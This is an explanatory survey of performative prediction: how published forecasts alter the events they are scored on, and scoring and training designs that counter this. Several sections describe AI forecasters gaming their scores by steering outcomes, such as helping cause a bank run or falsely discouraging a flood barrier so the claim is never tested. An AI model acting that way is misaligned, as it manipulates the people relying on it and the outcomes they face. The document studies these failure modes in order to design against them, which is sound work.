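The bot team's score rose from −20 in mid-2025 to about −1 in spring 2026, so a claim of parity that was wrong for 2024 models may be right for 2026 models. That would not validate the older backtests, which tested different models.

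## When a forecast changes the outcome it is scored on

The Brier score and other proper scores reward honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the event. Weather forecasts meet this condition, as does any forecast that nobody reads. But people who read a trained forecaster's forecasts may act on them and change the outcome. Researchers call a forecast that affects its own outcome "performative."

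Some forecasts lead people to prevent the predicted event. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and gives those at high risk extra follow-up care. If the care works, fewer of them return than the model predicted, so the forecast is self-defeating. A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted event more likely. In another of the paper's examples, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Forecasts can also fulfill themselves when depositors read that a bank may fail and rush to withdraw their money, or when traders buy a stock because a forecaster expects it to rise.

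Scores can mislead in both cases. If a forecast of 0.7 prompts care that lowers the chance of readmission to 0.2, its expected Brier score is 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5, even though the warning helped the patient. The forecast of death gets an excellent score even if treatment would have saved the patient.

### How a dishonest forecast can score better

If publishing a forecast p changes an event's probability to 0.1 + 0.5p, then the only forecast that is still correct after publication, called a fixed point, is 0.2, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

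| Published forecast | True probability afterwards | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The forecast of 0 gets the best score even though it is wrong, since the event still happens one time in ten. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the true probability. A forecast normally can't change the second term. Here, forecasting 0 instead of 0.2 raises the first term from 0 to 0.01 but lowers the second from 0.16 to 0.09.

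The log score has the same flaw, although it rules out a forecast of 0. In this example, the forecast with the best expected log score is about 0.05, which makes the true probability about 0.13.

The forecaster gains by making the event more predictable, whether or not anyone wants it to happen. If the probability were 0.4 + 0.5p instead, the fixed point would be 0.8, but the best-scoring forecast would be 1, which raises the true probability to 0.9. That would be a serious side effect if the forecast were about a war or a bank failure.

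A forecaster has much less to gain when its influence is weak. If the probability were 0.18 + 0.1p, the fixed point would still be 0.2, but the best forecast would be 0.16 and would improve the expected score by only 0.001. If the two forecasts were tested on separate sets of questions, each set would need about 400,000 questions before the average gain reached twice its standard error. With the stronger influence in the table, each set would need only about 160. A model could therefore plausibly learn to exploit strong influence during training, but the gain from weak influence would be hard to detect.

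### Stable and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two standards that are the same when forecasts don't affect outcomes. A model is stable if no other model would score better on the outcomes that result from using the first. It is optimal if it scores best when each model is scored on the outcomes that its own use would produce. In the table, 0.2 is stable and 0 is optimal.

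A coin whose bias depends on the forecast illustrates the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one. If the chance of heads is 70% after a forecast of 50%, and rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points added to the forecast, the stable forecast is 75%, because the chance of heads is then also 75%. The optimal forecast, which has the best expected Brier score, is about 83%, although heads then comes up only about 77% of the time.

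Regularly retraining a model on new outcomes tends to move its forecasts toward the stable forecast. If the model in the worked example starts at 0.6, the event would happen 40% of the time, and developers would retrain the model to forecast 0.4. The event would then happen 30% of the time, and each further round would halve the remaining distance to 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way for suitable scores if outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. Until the forecasts converge, developers may mistake the effect of their own forecasts for an independent change in the world.

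If outcomes respond strongly to forecasts, repeated retraining may never reach a stable forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that responses often jump because decision-makers act only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose a hospital gives follow-up care only to patients with a forecast readmission risk above 0.5, and the care lowers their actual risk from 0.7 to 0.2. No forecast can then be correct. A forecast of 0.7 triggers the care and turns out too high. After retraining, the model forecasts 0.2, so the care stops and the forecast is too low.

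Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that correct public forecasts can exist. Perdomo adds an efficient way to find calibrated forecasts, which works even when people's responses change abruptly with the forecast, as long as the forecaster can randomize.

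The hospital's model could forecast 0.49 for a random 60% of these patients and 0.51 for the rest. The first group gets no extra care and 70% return; the second gets extra care and 20% return. Overall, half the patients return, so the forecasts look calibrated when nearby forecasts are grouped together. But they give no information about which patients will return, and most patients don't get extra care that would have helped them.

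Calibration alone is a poor goal when people respond to forecasts. Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts can then have the worst available score. In an extreme case, people's responses might make an event's probability equal the forecast. A forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated with a Brier score of 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would always come true and score 0.

### Whether a different scoring rule would help

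Switching to another proper score doesn't remove the incentive. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies two kinds of response to yes-or-no forecasts. In one, the event's probability moves part of the way from its original value toward the forecast, as in the worked example. In the other, a very confident forecast pushes the probability back toward 0.5, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home.

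Chan proves that under any strictly proper score, a forecaster in either situation can gain by moving slightly away from the original probability, unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. In Chan's simulations, forecasters exaggerate when the probability drifts toward the forecast and are too moderate when a confident forecast pushes it back. The threat of an audit reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

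Chan counts every departure from the original probability as manipulation. That makes sense for drift, where the original probability is a fixed point, meaning it would stay accurate if published. But when a confident forecast pushes the event's probability toward 0.5, publishing the original number would make it wrong, so some of the departure is an honest correction.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, avoid this problem by treating fixed points as the honest forecasts. They show that, under reasonable assumptions about how outcomes respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is at the edge of the range. But for yes-or-no questions, they can design a proper score that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like, if they know a limit on how strongly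 the forecast influences the event.

Such a score would be hard to use in training. To keep the error in the worked example to one percentage point, a score of the type Oesterheld and colleagues use would have to penalize small errors near 2/3 about 4,000 times as heavily as the same errors near 1/2. A model trained on it might learn very little about events with roughly even odds. They prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

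With three or more outcomes, no proper score can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero for every response of a given strength. On a yes-or-no question, the forecast can only go up or down, and a steep enough score penalizes both moves heavily. With three outcomes, the forecaster can always shift probability among them in some direction with only a small penalty. If people's response to that shift makes the result more predictable, the forecaster gains by misreporting. When the forecast has little influence on the outcome, the smallest error that any score can guarantee grows roughly in proportion to that influence.

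Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated the errors under the Brier score. For yes-or-no questions with influence as strong as in the worked example, the largest error is 25 percentage points. For questions with five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random responses and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. On average, these forecasts were 0.100 away from the true probabilities, about the distance produced by moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. They were 0.152 away from the fixed point on average.

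These figures depend on responses the researchers invented. Their regression results imply an average influence of about 0.56, slightly more than the 0.5 in the worked example. Most real forecasts probably have far less influence, in which case the errors would be smaller.

### When several forecasts would be honest

A forecaster can have a choice of outcomes even if it reports only fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. After a forecast of p, the probability of a run is

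p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts are correct once published. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Minimizing the expected score rules out 0.6 but gives no reason to prefer the forecast after which the bank will probably survive over the one after which it will probably collapse.

If the forecaster does not have to report a fixed point, the forecast with the best expected score is that a run is certain. This forecast raises the probability of a run to 0.946 and has an expected score of 0.054 (lower is better), compared with about 0.078 for the best forecast near the low end. A forecaster that optimized only its score would therefore help cause the bank to fail.

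Repeatedly retraining on outcomes would lead to a fixed point without selecting it for its score. Any starting forecast below 0.6 would move to 0.1, and any above 0.6 would move to 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a process safer because the system doesn't select among fixed points to serve a goal. But what happens to the bank would still depend on the starting forecast.

### Which training setups reward influence

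In a backtest, the outcome is already settled, so a forecast can't change it. If an event has a true probability of 0.2, forecasting 0 gives an expected Brier score of 0.20, while forecasting 0.2 gives 0.16, so training discourages forecasting 0. The same applies to live questions if nobody outside the project acts on the forecasts. *FutureWorld*, for instance, stores its rollouts until the answers arrive, and a forecast of the temperature in Dallas couldn't affect the weather even if people acted on it.

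A forecast's influence on the outcome can affect the reward when a developer publishes forecasts or trades on them, then trains on the results. How much the model learns to influence outcomes depends on how the developer compares rollouts. Suppose the model in the worked example sometimes forecasts 0 and sometimes 0.2. The table shows the expected Brier scores when the model makes the two forecasts on separate questions, and when it makes both on the same question and the developer publishes one at random.

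| Comparison | Forecast of 0 | Forecast of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, every forecast published | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Same question, one forecast published at random | 0.15 | 0.13 |

When the two forecasts are compared on separate questions, the forecast of 0 gets credit for making its events more predictable. When they are compared on the same question, both are scored on the outcome that the published forecast helped to produce, so the one closer to the resulting probability scores better on average. GRPO compares forecasts on the same question, so it should remove most of the reward for influence, as long as all rollouts in a group share one real outcome. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods lead to fixed points if they treat the outcome as given while improving the forecast.

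PPO usually compares a rollout's reward with a learned estimate of that reward. If the developer makes and publishes a single rollout per question, the reward still includes any effect the forecast had on the outcome. Developers can also accidentally select for influence on outcomes when they choose between finished models. If two models publish forecasts on different questions and the developer keeps the one with the better live score, that model may be the one that did more to make its events predictable.

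Trading profits create a further incentive, because a trader can bet on an unlikely event and then help to cause it.

### Would a model trained without influence seek it later?

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a system built only to forecast accurately. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes the problems in the story: the system's forecasts become self-fulfilling, the goal of accuracy favors a more predictable world, and part of the system begins to think strategically.

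John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that this would not happen by default. A learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself just as it does in any other data. A model could know that a system called Predict-O-Matic publishes influential forecasts without recognizing that the forecast it is now producing is one of them.

Much of the disagreement in the comments was about the training setup. A model that learns from a fixed set of past events gains nothing by finding self-fulfilling forecasts. If developers instead have it forecast future events and score it on what happens, training can favor versions that account for their own influence on the outcome. Most forecasters in this field are trained by reinforcement learning on past questions, so this is less of a risk for them.

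Safe training data does not determine how a model will behave later, however. Two models could give identical forecasts on past questions even if one gives its best estimate of the probability and the other gives the number with the best expected score. Those numbers are the same when forecasts have no influence, so no backtest could distinguish the models. If both then published forecasts in the worked example and accurately predicted how people would respond, the first would forecast 0.2 and the second would forecast 0.

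The case against worrying is that the second model would have to do three things its training never rewarded: realize that people will read the forecast, predict their response, and prefer a good score to an accurate answer. None of the work described here tests whether trained language-model forecasters do this. Researchers could start by telling a model how the public will respond to its forecast and checking whether it reports the fixed point or the number with the best score.

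A system can also drift toward self-fulfilling forecasts without self-awareness. One commenter described a system that predicts one of two outcomes, A or B, in each round, choosing each as often as it has happened before. B always happens when the system predicts it, but A happens only 99% of the time when predicted. If the system predicts B half the time, B happens in 50.5% of rounds, so the system predicts B slightly more often, until eventually it predicts only B. Developers who keep retraining on the results of published forecasts could unintentionally produce a similar drift.

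### How much forecasts change outcomes in practice

The best experimental evidence comes from elections. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced voting in a simulated election. According to Pew Research Center, the turnout experiment had 1,171 participants from an online panel that was not a random sample. Pew adds that other studies have produced conflicting results on whether people vote more when unsure who will win.

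People's decisions in a simulated election may not match what they do on election day. Lower turnout changes the winner only if one side loses more votes than the other. *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"* acknowledges that the research can't show whether forecasts decided the 2016 US presidential election. A forecast that makes underconfident people more certain may also leave them better informed.

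The stories about 2016 are suggestive but much weaker evidence. Hillary Clinton said people had apologized to her for not voting, explaining that they had thought she didn't need them. James Comey, then the FBI director, later acknowledged that his assumption that Clinton would win was a factor in his decision to tell Congress about the reopened investigation into her emails. A forecast may have contributed to that assumption, but so could ordinary polls. Still, Comey's case suggests that a forecast could matter more by changing one powerful person's decision than by keeping some voters at home.

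*Real-Life Examples* also includes a 2014 projection that Ebola cases could reach 1.4 million by early 2015 without further intervention. The actual number was far lower, and people later credited the projection with helping to trigger the international response. Nobody can observe how the epidemic would have gone without the projection.

Researchers have good data on prediction market prices but little on their effects. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that a public price can coordinate donors, journalists and politicians, especially if a price change lasts. After the June 2024 presidential debate, Polymarket's price for a Trump victory rose by 11 percentage points but was only 2 points above its starting level four hours later. After the July assassination attempt on Trump, a similar rise lasted all four hours. Nechepurenko expects the second change to have had more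 influence, but the study doesn't measure what donors or voters did, and they would also have reacted to the news itself. Nechepurenko notes that earlier research found mixed effects of public forecasts on behavior and that claims about these effects are often overstated.

Prediction market prices are easy to move. After a dubious poll showed the singer Kid Rock ahead in Michigan's 2018 Senate race, the price of a bet on Senator Debbie Stabenow's reelection fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. The poll influenced traders, but this example doesn't show that the price affected the election.

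Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that people absorb AI forecasts. The study took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and compared the crowd forecast from before November with the one from the following February. The crowd had moved toward the forecasts of three language models, but mostly because the models' forecasts and the crowd's later forecast were both closer to the truth than its earlier one. After adjusting for this, the crowd moved an extra 0.23 percentage points toward the models for every 10 points between its earlier forecast and theirs. The 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 0.73, which is compatible with no effect and with a modest one.

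The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as its estimate. Its models, including GPT-4o, were newer than any the crowd could have used in February 2023, so it may have looked for the influence of the wrong forecasts. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters, and they were considerably more accurate than these models. Less experienced people using the better models of late 2026 might defer to AI more. Even then, a change in what people believe would not show that the forecast had changed the event.

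Spiro found clearer evidence of a related risk, which is that different models make similar errors. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If many people relied on such models, consulting different ones would do little to diversify their forecasts. People's responses would then tend to push events in the same direction instead of canceling out.

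## Scoring forecasts that people act on

Suppose a river has a 70% chance of flooding a town, or 10% if the town puts up a temporary barrier. The town will build the barrier if the published forecast is 50% or higher. No published forecast can be correct, as with the hospital that gives follow-up care only above a threshold. A forecast of 70% gets the barrier built, which lowers the chance of a flood to 10%, while a forecast of 10% leaves the town without a barrier, so the chance stays at 70%.

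Under the Brier score, the forecaster does best by forecasting near the threshold. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.2500 and gets the town its barrier, while a forecast of 0.499 has an expected score of 0.2504 and leaves the town without one. The scores are nearly equal, although the town is seven times as likely to flood without the barrier.

The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving two conditional forecasts, such as a 0.1 probability of a flood if the town builds the barrier and a 0.7 probability if it doesn't. Both numbers stay correct whatever the town decides. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures separately for several levels of future emissions.

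### When a conditional forecast has a correct answer

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. In the flood example, the forecast influences the town's decision, and the decision influences the flood. Once the town has decided, the forecast makes no further difference. If the forecast can also affect the outcome in another way, a correct conditional forecast may not exist.

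Such side effects are easy to overlook. If households read the forecast and buy their own pumps, the chance of a flood without the barrier again depends on the forecast. The forecaster can make the forecasts conditional on the pumps as well as the barrier, but that takes four forecasts instead of two. Conditioning on ten such yes-or-no responses would take 1,024.

Boeken and colleagues also assume that nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose the town's engineers privately know when heavy rain is coming and build the barrier mostly in those years. Floods could then be more common in years with a barrier, and an accurate conditional forecast would make the barrier look harmful. The town wants to know how the barrier would affect flooding, but the forecast only estimates how often floods happen when there is one.

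### Only one of the forecasts gets a score

The town either builds the barrier or doesn't, so only one of the two conditional forecasts can be scored. A forecaster can exploit this by influencing the town's decision.

Suppose a weaker barrier would lower the risk from 0.9 to 0.4. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the town builds the barrier, and the forecast of 0.4 has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk would be 0.9 even with the barrier, the town doesn't build it. The forecast of 0.9 without the barrier then has a much better expected score of 0.09, and nobody can test the false claim because the barrier doesn't exist.

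A forecaster can also steer a decision toward the option it knows most about. Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who uses two prediction markets to choose between two developers in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011). The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes A's chance is 70% can earn money by correcting A's price, but only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore has a reason to push B's price below 70%, even though the original 80% was right.

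Asking for conditional forecasts is therefore not enough. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary proper score, applied to the action people take, rewards correct forecasts under every way of making the decision. A forecaster can sometimes score better by being wrong even about the action people take. In an example from *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026), the true probabilities are 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under the other. Honest forecasts lead people to take the less predictable action, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.25. Incorrectly forecasting 0.4 for both leads them to take the other action and gives a better expected score of 0.21. This example depends on a contrived decision rule, but in the weak barrier example the town only has to compare the risks.

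#### Leaving some decisions to chance

Chen and colleagues remove the incentive by having the decision-maker take every action with some known probability, then dividing the score by that probability. Suppose the town follows the forecast 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time, by lot. With honest forecasts, the expected weighted score is

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33.

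The probabilities cancel, so each forecast counts equally, however likely the town is to take the action it is about. The forecaster can no longer raise its expected score by steering the decision, and a false claim about the barrier now lowers that score. Both rows of the table use the honest forecast of 0.9 for the case without the barrier.

| Forecast with the barrier | What the town usually does | Expected Brier score, no lottery | Expected weighted score, 10% lottery |
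|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (true) | Builds | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 (false) | Does not build | 0.09 | 0.58 |

The drawback is that some towns lose the lottery and go without a barrier that would have helped. Making the lottery rarer does less harm but makes the scores erratic. If the unlikely action has a 1% chance, its score is multiplied by 100 when it happens, and in training a few such cases would dominate the updates. Chen and colleagues prove that a score can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of happening, so this tradeoff can't be avoided.

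A lottery is easier to justify when nobody knows which option is better or when there isn't enough for everyone. A hospital that can make follow-up calls to only half of its eligible patients could choose them at random. Each patient's outcome would then test one of the two forecasts, and because the choice was random, the difference between the groups would show the effect of the calls.

#### Scoring without a lottery

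Boeken and colleagues discuss two other solutions. One is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. Suppose the town values avoiding a flood at 1 and the weaker barrier costs 0.2. Building it is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average, and not building is worth 0.1, so a forecaster rewarded this way has no reason to discourage the town from building it. But forecasting a 0.3 chance of a flood with the barrier would lead to the same decision and earn the same reward as forecasting the correct 0.4. They therefore add a proper score, scaled down so it can never outweigh the difference in value between two actions.

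This requires the decision-maker to assign a numerical value to every outcome and to know the smallest possible difference in value between the actions. It also gives the forecaster a stake in what happens, which many developers would rather avoid.

The other solution is to remove the unpredictability of the event, q(1 − q), from the expected Brier score, since that is the term a forecaster gains by changing. If n similar cases had the same action and forecast p, and a share s of the events happened, an unbiased estimate of the remaining term, (p − q)², is

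(p − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

If the forecast is 0.4 for each of 100 cases and the event happens in 30 of them, this is 0.01 − 0.0021 = 0.0079. The method could suit a hospital with thousands of similar patients, but it can't score a forecast about a single treaty. It also removes only the reward for steering, and still doesn't penalize a false claim about an action nobody takes.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody read

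When thousands of people may respond to a forecast in ways nobody can list, the developer can hide some forecasts and score only those. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system trained this way a counterfactual oracle. Each forecast has a small random chance of being hidden from everyone. If it is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. The oracle gets no reward for forecasts that people read, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. The best forecast is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the forecast.

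In the flood example, that forecast is 0.7. Many readers instead want to know what will happen now that the forecast is public. An engineer deciding whether to build the barrier needs the 0.7, which is the risk of flooding if the town does nothing. If an insurer knows that the town will build in response to the forecast, it needs the 0.1, the risk with the barrier in place. If the developer publishes 0.7 without explaining that it assumes no barrier, the forecaster will look badly wrong, since only one in ten towns that build will flood.

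Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same gap in an experiment with 26 fictional companies. A small neural network forecasts each company's profit, and publishing the forecast changes that profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication. During training, the network's error falls to zero only on forecasts that stay hidden.

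Scoring only hidden forecasts also discards most of the outcomes. If a developer withholds 5% of 1,000 forecasts, only about 50 are left to score. The standard error of the average score grows by a factor of √(1,000/50), or about 4.5. With a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, it rises from 0.006 to 0.028, which is larger than GPT-OSS-120b's entire improvement from training with the Brier reward. Scoring 1,000 hidden forecasts would take 20,000 questions, and the people who would have read those hidden forecasts would get no warning.

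This problem arises when a developer wants to learn from forecasts that customers are already using. Training on past questions or unpublished forecasts avoids it.

The hidden forecasts have to be a random sample. If a developer hides only the forecasts that customers care least about, the scores are weak evidence of how accurate the influential ones are. Nobody should ask another forecaster the same question, either. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the first system might then forecast a world in which people read the second system's answer. This condition is hard to meet now that many companies sell AI forecasts. If a town gets nearly the same number from several models, hiding one forecast changes very little.

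Hidden forecasts also can't test claims about actions that people take only because of a forecast. If the town builds a barrier only when warned, a hidden forecast can't show how well the barrier works. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a design in which forecasts are hidden only inside the system's own planning model. Developers then wouldn't need to withhold real forecasts, but the answer would depend on how accurately the system models a world without those forecasts.

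### Audits and competing forecasters

A developer could also penalize dishonest forecasts directly. In Chan's model, an auditor imposes a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the forecast and the honest probability. Take the earlier example in which a forecast of p makes the event's probability 0.1 + 0.5p and the honest forecast is 0.2. If the expected penalty is k/2 times the squared distance, the forecast with the best total is

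0.2 − 0.3/k.

With k = 3 the forecaster reports 0.10, and with k = 30 it reports 0.19, still below 0.2. Chan's solution is to replace the Brier score with a fixed reward minus the penalty. Honest reporting is then exactly optimal, because the forecaster gains nothing from a more predictable event.

The auditor has to know the honest probability, which is a weakness because an auditor who knew it wouldn't need the forecaster. Chan acknowledges this, and also doubts whether anyone can fine an algorithm. The second problem seems minor in reinforcement learning, since a developer can subtract the penalty from the reward. The reference forecasts in the reward for Mantic's agent already work somewhat like an imperfect auditor.

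*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) has two or more forecasters compete. Each gives a conditional forecast for every action, and its final score is its own proper score minus the average proper score of the others. All forecasters are scored on the same action and outcome, so making the outcome more predictable raises the others' scores just as much.

In the weak-barrier example, suppose both forecasters falsely say that the risk would be 0.9 with the barrier. The town doesn't build, and both get zero. Either forecaster could do better by reporting the true risk of 0.4, because the town would then build the barrier if it believes the more hopeful forecast for each action. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score would be 0.24 and the rival's 0.49, so the honest forecaster would win by 0.25. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing its report alone,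 the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are correct. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can guarantee this result.

The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters make mistakes, and a town that always believes the most hopeful forecast will often pick an action that one of them has overestimated. Averaging the forecasts is safer, but Hudson's proof for averaging covers only two forecasters acting independently. With three or more, all of them might understate how good the best action is, and no single forecaster could move the average enough to correct it.

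Hudson tested the method in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing which action the decision-maker chose. Without competition, the models' accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kept improving. Competition between two different forecasts from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and did so faster than training the model in a setting where its forecasts had no influence.

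Hudson's score is closely related to GRPO, because subtracting the average of the other rollouts instead of the whole group's average only multiplies the advantage by a constant. A developer who has people act on one combined forecast and scores the whole group on the resulting outcome is therefore already using Hudson's score. But the guarantee also depends on how people combine the forecasts, and Hudson's experiments did not include language models.

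### How well AI forecasters answer conditional questions

There is much less evidence on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found them significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they partly misunderstood the task. In November 2026, the experts Alexander spoke to still considered AI worse than the best superforecasters at these questions. The institute expects results from a new test within a few months.

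A model can also interpret a conditional question correctly and still mislead the person asking. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 about an event, caused mainly by AI, that does more than $1 billion in damage. The model gave a probability of 62% if the US legislated a pause in training advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave such a law only a 1.5% chance and predicted that Congress would pass one mainly after a severe shock, which would also make heavy damage likely. It did not reason that a pause would cause a disaster, so a legislator would be wrong to read the difference between the two numbers as the effect of voting for a pause.

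FutureSearch now sells forecasts meant to answer the causal question. It prompts the model to imagine advising the decision-maker and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. The company says this works when a specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Grantmaking usually meets all four conditions. The restrictions are sensible, but the company bases its claim on reading the model's reasoning and reports no test of the causal forecasts' accuracy.

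Researchers can run such a test in a simulated world, where they can replay the same moment with and without an action. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested 24 models this way. For one set of questions, they paused eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game, at turn 60 and played each forward 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities. The models read a report on the game and made a forecast, then learned one true fact about what happened later and forecast again.

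When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount. On average, the fact did not improve their forecasts. The squared distance from the true probability averaged 0.119 after they learned the fact, compared with 0.064 for a base rate that was drawn from other games and ignored the fact. No model beat that base rate. But the models were almost equally far off before they learned the fact, and they were also less accurate than the base rate on a separate set of ordinary questions about the game. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that the models forecast this game poorly in general.

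The models did better on vaccination. Lee and colleagues simulated four epidemics among 5,000 people and asked the models how many more people would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population were vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, but that baseline is easy to beat. On the same epidemics without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations. The models also had little time to reason, because the researchers chose the lowest reasoning setting where they could.

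Lee and colleagues suggest training forecasters in such worlds, where every action would have an outcome to score. A forecaster then couldn't benefit from steering the choice, and nobody would have to leave a real town without a barrier to test a forecast. It is unclear whether the skill would carry over to real events. Randomized trials could test this, since they report what happened both with and without a treatment. A developer could collect trials whose results came out after the model's knowledge cutoff and ask the model to forecast the outcome for each group.

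### Choosing how to score a forecast

Before choosing a score, a developer should ask who will see the forecast before the question resolves, and what those people could change.

| Who could act on the forecast | How to score it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or only people who can't affect the outcome | Plain forecast, ordinary Brier score | None |
| A known decision-maker with a few options | One forecast per option, weighted by the chance of each | Some decisions made by lot |
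| Many people with unpredictable responses | Score a random sample of withheld forecasts | Most outcomes go unused |

Most training falls in the first row. When a known decision-maker can't accept a lottery, conditional forecasts are still useful, but only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored. The developer should then compare each rollout only with others on the same question, and test forecasts for the other options in simulations or randomized trials.

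Withheld forecasts can also show whether the extra work is necessary. If events with similar forecasts happen about equally often whether the forecasts are published or withheld, publishing probably has little influence on average, and plain scoring is enough. But this check takes many questions. With 50 withheld forecasts, 950 published ones and events that happen about 30% of the time, the difference would have to be about 13 percentage points to stand out from chance. Detecting a difference of 6 points would take about 250 withheld forecasts out of 5,000.
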